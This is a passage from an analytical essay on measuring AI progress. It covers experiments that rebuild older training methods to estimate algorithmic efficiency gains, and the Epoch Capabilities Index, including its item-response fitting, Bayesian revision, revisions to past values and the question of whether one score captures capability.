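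The rate also differs between skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well. In mathematical reasoning, the attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising. A model trained with the same compute as its predecessors might therefore be much better at mathematics but little better at other tasks, and a single yearly rate would hide the difference.

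## Experiments that rebuild older training methods

Experiments avoid the selection problem that Whitfill found in regressions on published models. Researchers can train one model with an old method and another with a new one, using the same text, and measure how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. This resembles running an old chess program on a modern computer, except that only the training method survives, so researchers have to train the old model from scratch.

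Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, rebuilt older training methods for language models to find out which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated. The team revised the paper in 2026, halving some of its main figures. Unless otherwise noted, the figures below come from the revision.

### Removing one invention at a time

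The team started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced single components with older ones. They retuned the learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the parameters) for every version, because a good component can look poor at the wrong rate. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

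| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW rule for adjusting parameters instead of a simpler one (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | Under 1.05 |

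None of these changes doubled efficiency on its own. To see how they combine, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" that resembles the 2017 original by reverting four components at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. When the starting point was an LSTM, the type of network that the Transformer replaced, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

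In both comparisons, the measured gain falls short of the prediction by a factor of about 2.7. The same four components cause both shortfalls, because the prediction of 21.7 includes the measured step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. When the team compared individual training runs instead, the modern Transformer's advantage over the retro one was 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. Multiplying separate gains probably overstates their combined effect, but perhaps by only a third.

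The researchers' explanation is that an old part may work worse in a modern design than it did with other parts from its own time, like a Model T engine in a new car. In that case, replacing a modern part with an older one exaggerates the modern part's contribution. Chess engines and the computers they ran on depended on each other in a similar way.

Some improvements are hard to test in such a small model, including mixture-of-experts designs (which run only part of the network for each word), better training text, and better ways of splitting text into units. Other studies estimate these gains at factors of 2, at most 3, and 1.68. Multiplying them in brings the total to about 80, still far short of 22,000.

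### A gap that widens with compute

The missing gain might appear only in larger training runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss because they estimated that no amount of training could remove that part. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The gap between the modern and retro Transformers hardly changed with size.

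The remaining loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of these two amounts, which grows roughly as C^0.4. Extrapolated to 2017 levels of compute, the advantage is 77-fold. The paper compares this with a 60-fold gain that it attributes to Ho and colleagues, but their published estimate for the Transformer was 7.2-fold, with an interval whose upper end is below 77.

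A second change also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues used scaling laws to recommend that developers put more of any extra compute into bigger models than into additional text. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, which is known as Chinchilla scaling. Kaplan's recipe was nearly as good in the range he had tested, but its disadvantage grows with compute and reaches a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 level. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this factor from the scaling laws without training any models. They assumed that developers followed each recipe while it was current, which is uncertain.

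At the 2023 level of compute, the step from the LSTM to an early Transformer with Kaplan's recipe gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction gives 3.7-fold, and everything else gives about 2.6-fold. Most of the 2.6 comes from a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts, which the researchers took from other studies. The total gain is about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the researchers divide the total on a logarithmic scale, where the first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360), or 88%.

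Most commentary on the paper uses the first version, which gave larger gains but almost the same division.

| Result | First version, 2025 | Revision, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer over LSTM, smallest models | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| The same, extrapolated to 2017 compute | 91 | 77 |
| LSTM to early Transformer, at 2023 compute | 725 | 352 |
| All changes together, at 2023 compute | 6,930 | 3,360 |
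| Share from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

### Measured progress with nothing new invented

If a new method's advantage grows with compute, that one invention can look like a series of inventions. Suppose the advantage over an old method is proportional to C^0.4, where C is training compute, and C grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. The advantage then grows by a factor of 4.1^0.4, or 1.76, every year. In the example below, the new method starts out 50 times as efficient as the LSTM, and the method itself doesn't change afterwards.

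| Year | Training compute | Gain measured against the LSTM | Gain measured against the new method of year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 17 | 155 | 1 |
| 4 | 283 | 478 | 1 |
| 6 | 4,750 | 1,478 | 1 |

Efficiency measured against the LSTM doubles every 15 months, which on a logarithmic scale is more than half of the 2.7-fold yearly improvement Ho and colleagues found. Their equation assumed that every architecture benefits equally from model size and training text, so a gap between architectures that widens with scale would tend to appear as progress over time. Scale dependence could also help explain why Erdil and Besiroglu found that compute requirements fell faster for higher image-recognition accuracy, which takes more compute to reach.

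The last column shows no progress, although it describes the same models. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing compute. The models' measured efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and by 0% relative to ordinary Transformers. (The 63% is slightly below the table's figure because it corresponds to an exponent of about 0.35.) A rate of progress in training efficiency therefore needs a stated reference method, much as a claim of acceleration needs a stated scale.

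The 0% figure assumes that mixture-of-experts gives a constant 2-fold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in 2026 by Forethought, a group that studies how advanced AI may develop, cites two studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain keeps growing with compute. If the studies are right, even the rate measured against ordinary Transformers would be positive, again without a new invention.

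Another way to measure progress is to hold compute fixed. Forethought takes two estimates of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 from the paper's first version. The gain is 21,400-fold if compute follows its historical trend, but 155-fold if every training run uses 10¹⁸ operations. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to 13. Even then, most of the gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The changes that don't depend on scale improved efficiency 2.6-fold over six years, a rate that doubles it about once every four years.

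Training contests also hold scale fixed. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines the NanoGPT Speedrun, in which people compete to train a model of fixed size to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Every record is fully documented, which is rare in this field, but the contest can't measure gains that appear only in larger models.

A slower rate at fixed compute suggests that efficiency would improve more slowly if compute stopped growing. Forethought points out that the slower rate also makes past progress a worse guide to future progress. Methods that are useless at today's scale may become useful with more compute, and nobody knows how many there are or how large their gains would be. If compute stopped growing at a much higher level than today's, researchers could have more improvements left to find than they had in the past.

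### What the small training runs leave open

The main weakness of the reconstruction is its extrapolation. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs in the first version used less than 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions extend about five orders of magnitude further. Over that range, small errors in the exponents can change the result substantially. The Transformer's advantage grows about 87-fold with the published exponents, but would grow only 16-fold if the LSTM's exponent were 0.075 instead of 0.067. The paper's sensitivity tests give totals from 485 to 35,860.

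Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found little published guidance for LSTMs. In the first version, turning off dropout, a setting that earlier LSTM researchers had recommended, cut the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Further improvements like this could change the exponent as well as the level.

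Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already proposed the distinction between gains that depend on compute and gains that don't, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and counted the steps each needed to match an unmodified model. Three changes that they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.48 in the smaller model and 1.80 in the larger. Two changes that they expected to help only at large scale gave gains of 0.67 and 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.93 and 0.96 in the larger, where a gain below 1 means that the change wasted compute.

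This is weak support for scale dependence. The test covers only two sizes, and neither of the supposedly scale-dependent methods beat the unmodified model. One of them, multi-query attention, mainly makes a finished model generate text faster, so a test of training efficiency misses its main benefit. The combined gain that was supposed to be independent of scale fell by almost half. The published figures also conflict. At the larger size, the model with sparse attention, in which each word draws on only some earlier words, ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model (3.418 against 3.542). By the team's definition, that means a gain of at least 1, but they report 0.96.

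Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, guesses that compute-dependent inventions account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. Josephson belongs to the same team, and the guess relies mainly on the team's survey of older papers. The survey estimates a 20- to 50-fold gain from the Transformer, based on the compute that the original Transformer and its rivals needed for translation. Those figures show a large gain at one scale, but not how the gain changes with compute.

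Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data quality and left it out of their totals. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested it by combining seven model recipes with seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ operations per run and compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. The newer text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiplied, the combined factor would be 44, but the measured joint gain was 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 over the six years.

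The factor of 3.7 for recipes fits the guess in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that, apart from the Transformer, better learning methods have contributed less than tenfold since 2018. The factor of 12 for data is harder to apply to large models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering became harmful with enough compute. The recipe factor may be too low for large models, because much of the work on newer recipes went into keeping very large training runs stable, which a small experiment can't measure.

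Scale dependence doesn't explain recent progress well. Anson Ho notes in the February 2026 Epoch AI review that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is a more likely cause. The experiments also omit post-training, including the methods that produce reasoning models.

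## One ability score from many benchmarks

Loss on a text collection is a good way to compare training methods, but most people want to know how well models do mathematics, write programs or answer questions. Dozens of benchmarks measure these skills, each for a few years at most. To combine them into one capability series, researchers have used item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils who took different exams.

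### From pupils to AI systems

Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied the method to machine learning in 2019. They treated classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) as the pupils and each example as a question. Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo also used it to analyse how programs did on collections of video games. Researchers later used it on language models, partly to find out how few questions a test needs.

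These studies needed each system's results on individual questions, which are unpublished for many benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues therefore used each model's overall score on each benchmark, which let them cover far more benchmarks over a longer period, but with less precision. The score on MMLU, which has roughly 16,000 questions, counts only as much as the score on a test with a few dozen. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding information.

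### How a shared system joins two tests

Solving the ECI's formula, expected score = σ(α(C − D)), for the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty gives

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

where p is the score and α the benchmark's discrimination, or slope. Suppose system M scores 90% on test A and 20% on test B, while a newer system, N, scores 60% on B and never takes A. With both slopes equal to 1, M is 2.20 units above A's difficulty and 1.39 below B's, so B is 3.58 units harder than A. N is 0.41 units above B's difficulty, which puts it 1.79 above M.

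All of this depends on B's slope. The next table repeats the calculation with a slope of 2 for B and the same three scores.

| Quantity | B's slope is 1 | B's slope is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How much harder B is than A | 3.58 | 2.89 |
| N's lead over M | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| N's expected score on A | 98.2% | 95.7% |

If N came out a year after M, progress was either 1.79 or 0.90 units a year. The assumed slope sets the measured speed.

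Giving test A to N would help only a little to settle the slope. If A has 100 questions, N would be expected to get about 98 or 96 right, depending on the slope, and luck alone moves the score by about two. The slope is well determined only when several systems of different ability score in the middle range on both tests. None of the models linking GSM8K to OTIS Mock AIME scored in the middle range on both.

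The slopes of real benchmarks differ by more than a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Someone who tracked only ARC-AGI would therefore see more abrupt progress than someone who tracked only WeirdML.

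### Fitting 1,324 scores at once

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI had run some of the benchmarks itself, with the same set-up for every model. The other scores came from outside sources, whose prompts and software often differed from one model to the next. The researchers left out any model with three or fewer scores, since it would do little to connect benchmarks.

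The fit begins with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares routine then adjusts them together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a mild penalty on extreme values. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so the researchers set them by fixing the difficulty of WinoGrande, the common-sense test, at 0 and its slope at 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each.

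The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute. If the resulting scores rise steadily over time, that isn't because the method assumes they will, though it may partly come from the choice of curve. The researchers tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. We therefore can't tell from the scores which curve is right. In the example of M and N, the straight line with equal slopes would make N's lead 57% of the difference in difficulty between the tests, instead of 50%.

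Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them and the curve is nearly flat there. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

### The annual gain and the checks on it

From 2023 to late 2025, the best available model's score rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so a year's progress about equaled the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or four to five months of progress.

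To check whether this rate depended on the choice of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time. The median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that the rate doesn't depend much on any single benchmark, but the test can't detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share, such as their emphasis on mathematics and reasoning.

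In a second check, the researchers looked for the effect of developers training models to do well on particular tests. They compared benchmarks that at least one leading laboratory had used in its announcements with benchmarks that none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size (the average p-value was 0.22), so the result isn't statistically significant. But the comparison used only nine advertised benchmarks and ten others, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

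The strongest outside evidence comes from time horizons, which the research group METR measures on software tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, and it explained 85% of the variation in the rest. The fitted relation converts GPT-5's score of 2.65 to a time horizon of about three hours. Any two series that rise over time will correlate, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. But individual benchmarks also rise over time, and the median figure for the 18 with enough data was only 62%, so combining the tests seems to capture something that most single tests miss.

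The same relation converts the annual gain into a doubling time. The paper's text states a doubling time of about five months, but its formula gives just over four.

To test the series as a forecast, Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and compared it with what followed. Progress over the next year was slightly faster than the forecast. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, a kind absent from the earlier data. The researchers deliberately chose this unfavourable starting date, so an error this small is a fairly good result, though it comes from only one test over one year.

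Google DeepMind, whose models are among those scored, paid for the study, and two of its employees are co-authors. The code and data are public, so outsiders can easily repeat the calculations.

### The public index

Epoch AI had already used the method in the ECI, which launched with almost 40 benchmarks (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*) and now has 41 (Epoch AI's *Overview*). The index differs from the paper mainly in its units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, and the index sets them at 130 and 150. One unit therefore equals about 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

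This conversion makes the paper's scores comparable with the index as of 1 September 2026, which Epoch AI published with 90% intervals.

| Model | Released | Paper's score, converted to ECI points | ECI, September 2026 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.0 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.7 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 130 | Fixed |
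| o1 | December 2024 | 141.2 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 140.7 | 143.0 | 140.9–144.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 | Fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The intervals are narrowest between the two fixed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and widen on both sides. This is partly because each interval describes a model's position relative to those two. A model close to them therefore gets a precise score even if the distance between the two is uncertain.

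Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record score of 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. By 17 November, Fable 5.2 and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top two places, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*.

These scores allow a second, longer test of the paper's trend. Starting from GPT-5's 150 and adding 13 points a year gives 161 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The same calculation gives between 166 and 167 for 9 November, but Fable 5.2 scored more than seven points higher. Even about 16 points a year, the top of the paper's interval, gives only 170. The straight line fit well for ten months and was then too low. Bogaart and her co-authors point out that one model is a single data point.

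Few benchmarks can still measure models this strong. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how precisely a score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics, would determine a model's ECI. A score of 50% would give an ECI of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75, while a score of 95% would give 176, plus or minus about 4. These figures come from a deliberately simple model, but they suggest that GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the test is weak evidence of its exact capability, and that its ECI depends on whichever other benchmarks it has not yet mastered.

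### Thin data before 2023

Many of the scores for older benchmarks come from developers' own reports, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their favorable results. To counter this, it runs tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which include unfavorable results too. If these sources cover old models less well, those models' index values are too high and the series understates the progress since then.

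Even GPT-4's score is uncertain enough to change the estimated rate of progress. On the central estimate, the frontier gained 3.8 points over the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of its interval, the gain was 9.2 points, or about 7 a year, and if it was at the top, there was no gain.

Weaker models of the time have even less certain scores. In the September 2026 data, a small model called StableLM scores 54, with an interval from 33 to 72. This uncertainty hardly matters for a frontier series, but such models help determine how difficult the old benchmarks were. Errors in those difficulty estimates can spread to everything linked through the benchmarks.

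The standard index starts with models released in 2023. Epoch AI extended it back to December 2021 for earlier studies of the pace of progress, but left the extension out of its September 2026 analysis so that it could use the published scores directly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues also left earlier models out of their main results and added them only as a check. They had about 100 scores from before 2023, covering a handful of models.

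Adding those 100 scores lowered the estimated rate of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, which is below the original 95% interval. The extended fit implies that capability rose by 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though many users had the impression that the first jump was larger. The researchers suggest that people noticed the second jump less because many intermediate models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they also warn that GPT-3's score is especially unreliable.

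### The Bayesian version

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI published a new way of calculating the index, developed by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change is meant to give the scores better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models. The old method found one best-fitting set of values and estimated their uncertainty by repeating the fit on resampled data. In a Bayesian model, researchers first state which values are possible, then use the benchmark scores to work out which are more probable.

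The S-curve stays the same. As Epoch AI describes it, the procedure has three steps:

1. Before the fit, any capability or difficulty within a very wide range counts as equally likely. The slopes follow a common distribution, whose spread the fit learns from all the benchmarks together.
2. The computer draws at least 4,000 complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Sets that explain the scores well turn up more often.
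3. A linear conversion puts each set on the ECI scale. A model's ECI is its average over the sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of sets in which it is ahead. GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Bogaart and colleagues note that the old method could not give such probabilities.

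The new Bayesian model also treats errors more sensibly than least squares, which counts a five-point miss the same everywhere on the scale. It estimates each benchmark's noise from the data and makes it shrink towards 0% and 100%. The standard deviation is 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise at 50%. If s is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 at 90% and 2 at 99%. A five-point miss is therefore unremarkable near 50% but a clear anomaly near 100%.

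When the scores give little information about a benchmark's slope, the shared distribution of slopes keeps the estimate close to the typical slope. That is a reasonable guess, and the wide interval around N's score will reflect the uncertainty. But if test B's slope is twice the typical one, the central estimate will still exaggerate N's lead over M.

Perfect scores cause a new difficulty because the formula for the noise, a beta distribution, can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch AI therefore changes them to 0.1% and 99.9% first. Two weeks after the new version appeared, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. In a rough calculation, a model judged only by a perfect score on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a noise level of 10 points would rank about 4 ECI points higher if 100%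 becomes 99.9% than if it becomes 99%. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but the problem will grow as more models reach 100% on more tests.

The new rules also require at least four scores between 10% and 90% before a model gets an index value. A model that scores above 90% on nearly every benchmark could fail this requirement, as would a very weak model. Epoch AI therefore has to keep adding harder tests to score the best models.

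For models stronger than GPT-4, the change of method moved scores by only about one point on average, or roughly a month of progress at 13 points a year. The trend barely changes if such shifts are unrelated to release date. If models from early 2024 had each lost a point and models from late 2026 had each gained one, the average rate over those two and a half years would rise by 0.8 points a year, or about 6%. The new intervals, like the old ones, rest on the assumptions that one number can describe a model and that the S-curve is correct, so they don't include any error from those assumptions being wrong.

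### When past values move

The index can also change without any change of method. Every new score enters a joint fit of all models and benchmarks, so a model's value may shift even if nobody has tested it again. Fourteen models besides the two fixed ones can be matched between the 2025 paper and the September 2026 data. Their scores moved by 0.9 points on average over less than a year, and the largest change was 2.3 points, for Claude Opus 4. (Some of the differences may come from different settings for how long a model reasons.)

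Shifts of this size hardly affect a trend over several years, but they can greatly change one over a few months. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 in December. In the paper's figures, converted to index points, o1 scored 2.9 points higher than o1-mini. In the September 2026 data, it scored 6.0 points higher. Each model's score had changed by less than two points, but the measured gain over those three months had doubled. Revisions to the ECI change the gaps between models, whereas the Swedish chess volunteers kept every gap between engines the same when they lowered their whole rating list by 100 points.

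GPT-5 came out less than 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the index fixes the gap between them at 20 points. New evidence therefore can't change the measured rate of progress between the two releases, about 18 points a year, so it changes the rates before and after instead. Suppose later tests showed that the true gap between the two models was 10% larger than researchers had thought, and that Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-5 was unchanged in absolute terms. On the index, that lead would shrink from 24 points to 22, and progress since GPT-5's release in August 2025 would look slower, even though the new evidence concerned only an earlier period.

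Revisions have practical consequences when a decision depends on a fixed score. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 by March 2027. On 1 September 2026 the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 157.3 points. A revision slightly larger than the one to Claude Opus 4 would raise Kimi K3's score to 160 without the release of a new model.

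Economists face the same problem with national income figures, so they keep each published version to distinguish new growth from revisions to earlier figures. Epoch AI similarly stated the date of the data in its September analysis and offered the exact figures for download. Anyone comparing rates of progress from two publications should check that both used the same version of the index.

### Why the series cannot reach earlier decades

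To be placed on this scale, a system must share several benchmarks with other systems and have scores on them that are neither close to zero nor close to perfect. Companies can have trouble meeting that condition even with current models. Anthropic runs its own version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's figures aren't comparable with Epoch's because too few scores connect the private benchmarks to the public ones.

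The connections soon disappear for older systems. The oldest benchmark in the 2025 paper, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, dates from 2016. Researchers could still extend the series by a few years, because anyone can run some early language models, including GPT-2. Testing those models on a range of easy benchmarks would give more reliable values for 2019 and 2020 than the few published scores do.

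Before that, the typical system did one thing and could not have attempted any test in the index. The index also uses only scores from 0 to 1, so Epoch AI leaves out Elo-style ratings, which provide the longest records. Researchers could include chess by turning it into a benchmark with a percentage score and testing both old engines and modern language models on it. Suppose Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, scored 90% and a language model scored 20%. With a slope of 1 on the paper's scale, Deep Blue, which could not read a sentence, would rank 3.58 units above the language model in general capability, more than three times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

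## Whether a single score measures capability

If one number describes capability, a system that does better than another on one benchmark should, apart from noise, do better on all of them. This isn't true of Deep Blue and a language model, since each does better on some benchmarks. A single number may still be a reasonable simplification for language models, depending on how similarly different benchmarks rank them.

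### How far benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared the order in which 17 benchmarks rank models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. (Epoch's description of its method mentions 15 benchmarks and swaps the two category figures, presumably by mistake.)

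If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks rank two randomly chosen models in the same order 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 80% for benchmarks in the same category and 75% for benchmarks in different categories. A mathematics test therefore predicts the order of models on a coding test nearly as well as on another mathematics test, which is the main argument for a single score.

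The correlation depends heavily on which models are in the sample, though. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of its general ability and an independent skill specific to that test, which has a standard deviation of 1. In a sample covering many years of progress, general ability might have a standard deviation of 2, and the tests would correlate at 0.8. Among rivals released within a few months of each other, that standard deviation might be 0.5, and the tests would correlate at only 0.2. Shoe size and vocabulary similarly correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

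Epoch acknowledges this. METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests.

Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median correlation across 136 pairs is much steadier than the correlation for any single pair, but the pairs share models, so they aren't independent.

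Individual benchmarks correlate even more strongly with the ECI, with a median correlation of 0.90, partly because the index includes them. The lowest was 0.46, so the index is a poor guide to at least one benchmark. Overall, the correlations are good evidence that a model from 2026 is better than one from 2023 at most things that benchmarks test, but much weaker evidence about which of two models released in the same month is better.

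### Where models and people differ

Epoch has found a second dimension in benchmark scores, which it nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Comparisons between leading models show why a second dimension might be needed. Lee calculated separate index values for mathematics and software engineering in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, which Epoch later raised to 169, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

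Astra leads by two points if all the benchmarks count and trails by three if only the software benchmarks count. The five-point difference equals nearly five months of progress at 13 points a year.

Rankings differ much more between tests once people are included on the scale. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, educated people outside their field score about 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Experts score 81% and the best model 95%. But nearly everyone can solve the abstract visual puzzles in ARC-AGI, which are hard for many models that do well on GPQA. No single capability score can place people above a model on one test and below it on the other.

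In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal on short tasks that Google researchers wrote to be easy for people. Across 19 kinds of task, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the hardest tasks for models.

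Part of the reversal may arise because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one model failed. In areas where models are strong, a task probably has to be tricky for any of them to fail it, and tricky tasks are hard for people too.

### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026 a research group extended the index to four skills and added nine groups of people as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. The expected score on a benchmark becomes

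expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where the θs are a test-taker's four abilities, the a's are the weights that the benchmark gives them, d is its difficulty and c is the score from guessing. Because the abilities enter as a weighted sum, strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The group also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fitting procedure never settled on an answer.

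The researchers named the skills after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and freelance work | About level with skilled generalists |
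| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as BoolQ | Below people, but on scores from old models |

The last row is an artefact of missing data. The eight benchmarks that define this skill most clearly have no results from models newer than mid-2024, so nobody has checked whether people are still ahead. Many of the models tested on them scored around 90%.

Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the fit has to estimate four abilities from about six scores for the average test-taker. Without further assumptions, it produced different sets of skills on different runs, so the researchers added two. One is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The other is that each new release in a family, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the one before, and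 by more if the gap between releases was longer.

Both assumptions are plausible, and with them all ten runs found the same four skills. But the second, that new models improve, is awkward for measuring progress, because some of the estimated improvement of a new model with few scores comes from the assumption itself. This doesn't happen in the ordinary ECI.

Four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six, which the table follows. In those four, the human groups were on average 2.7 units lower in agentic capabilities, which would mean that models are about to overtake even committees of experts. In fluid intelligence, the same four runs put the best models below the average person. Both placements fit the scores equally well, so the data can't yet establish where people belong.

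The evidence for more than one skill is stronger than the evidence for these particular four. The extended model predicted scores left out of the fit far better than a one-skill version did, by about thirty times the margin of error. But this comparison included people and the puzzles that people find easy, which a single skill was bound to describe badly. The advantage might be much smaller for AI models alone.

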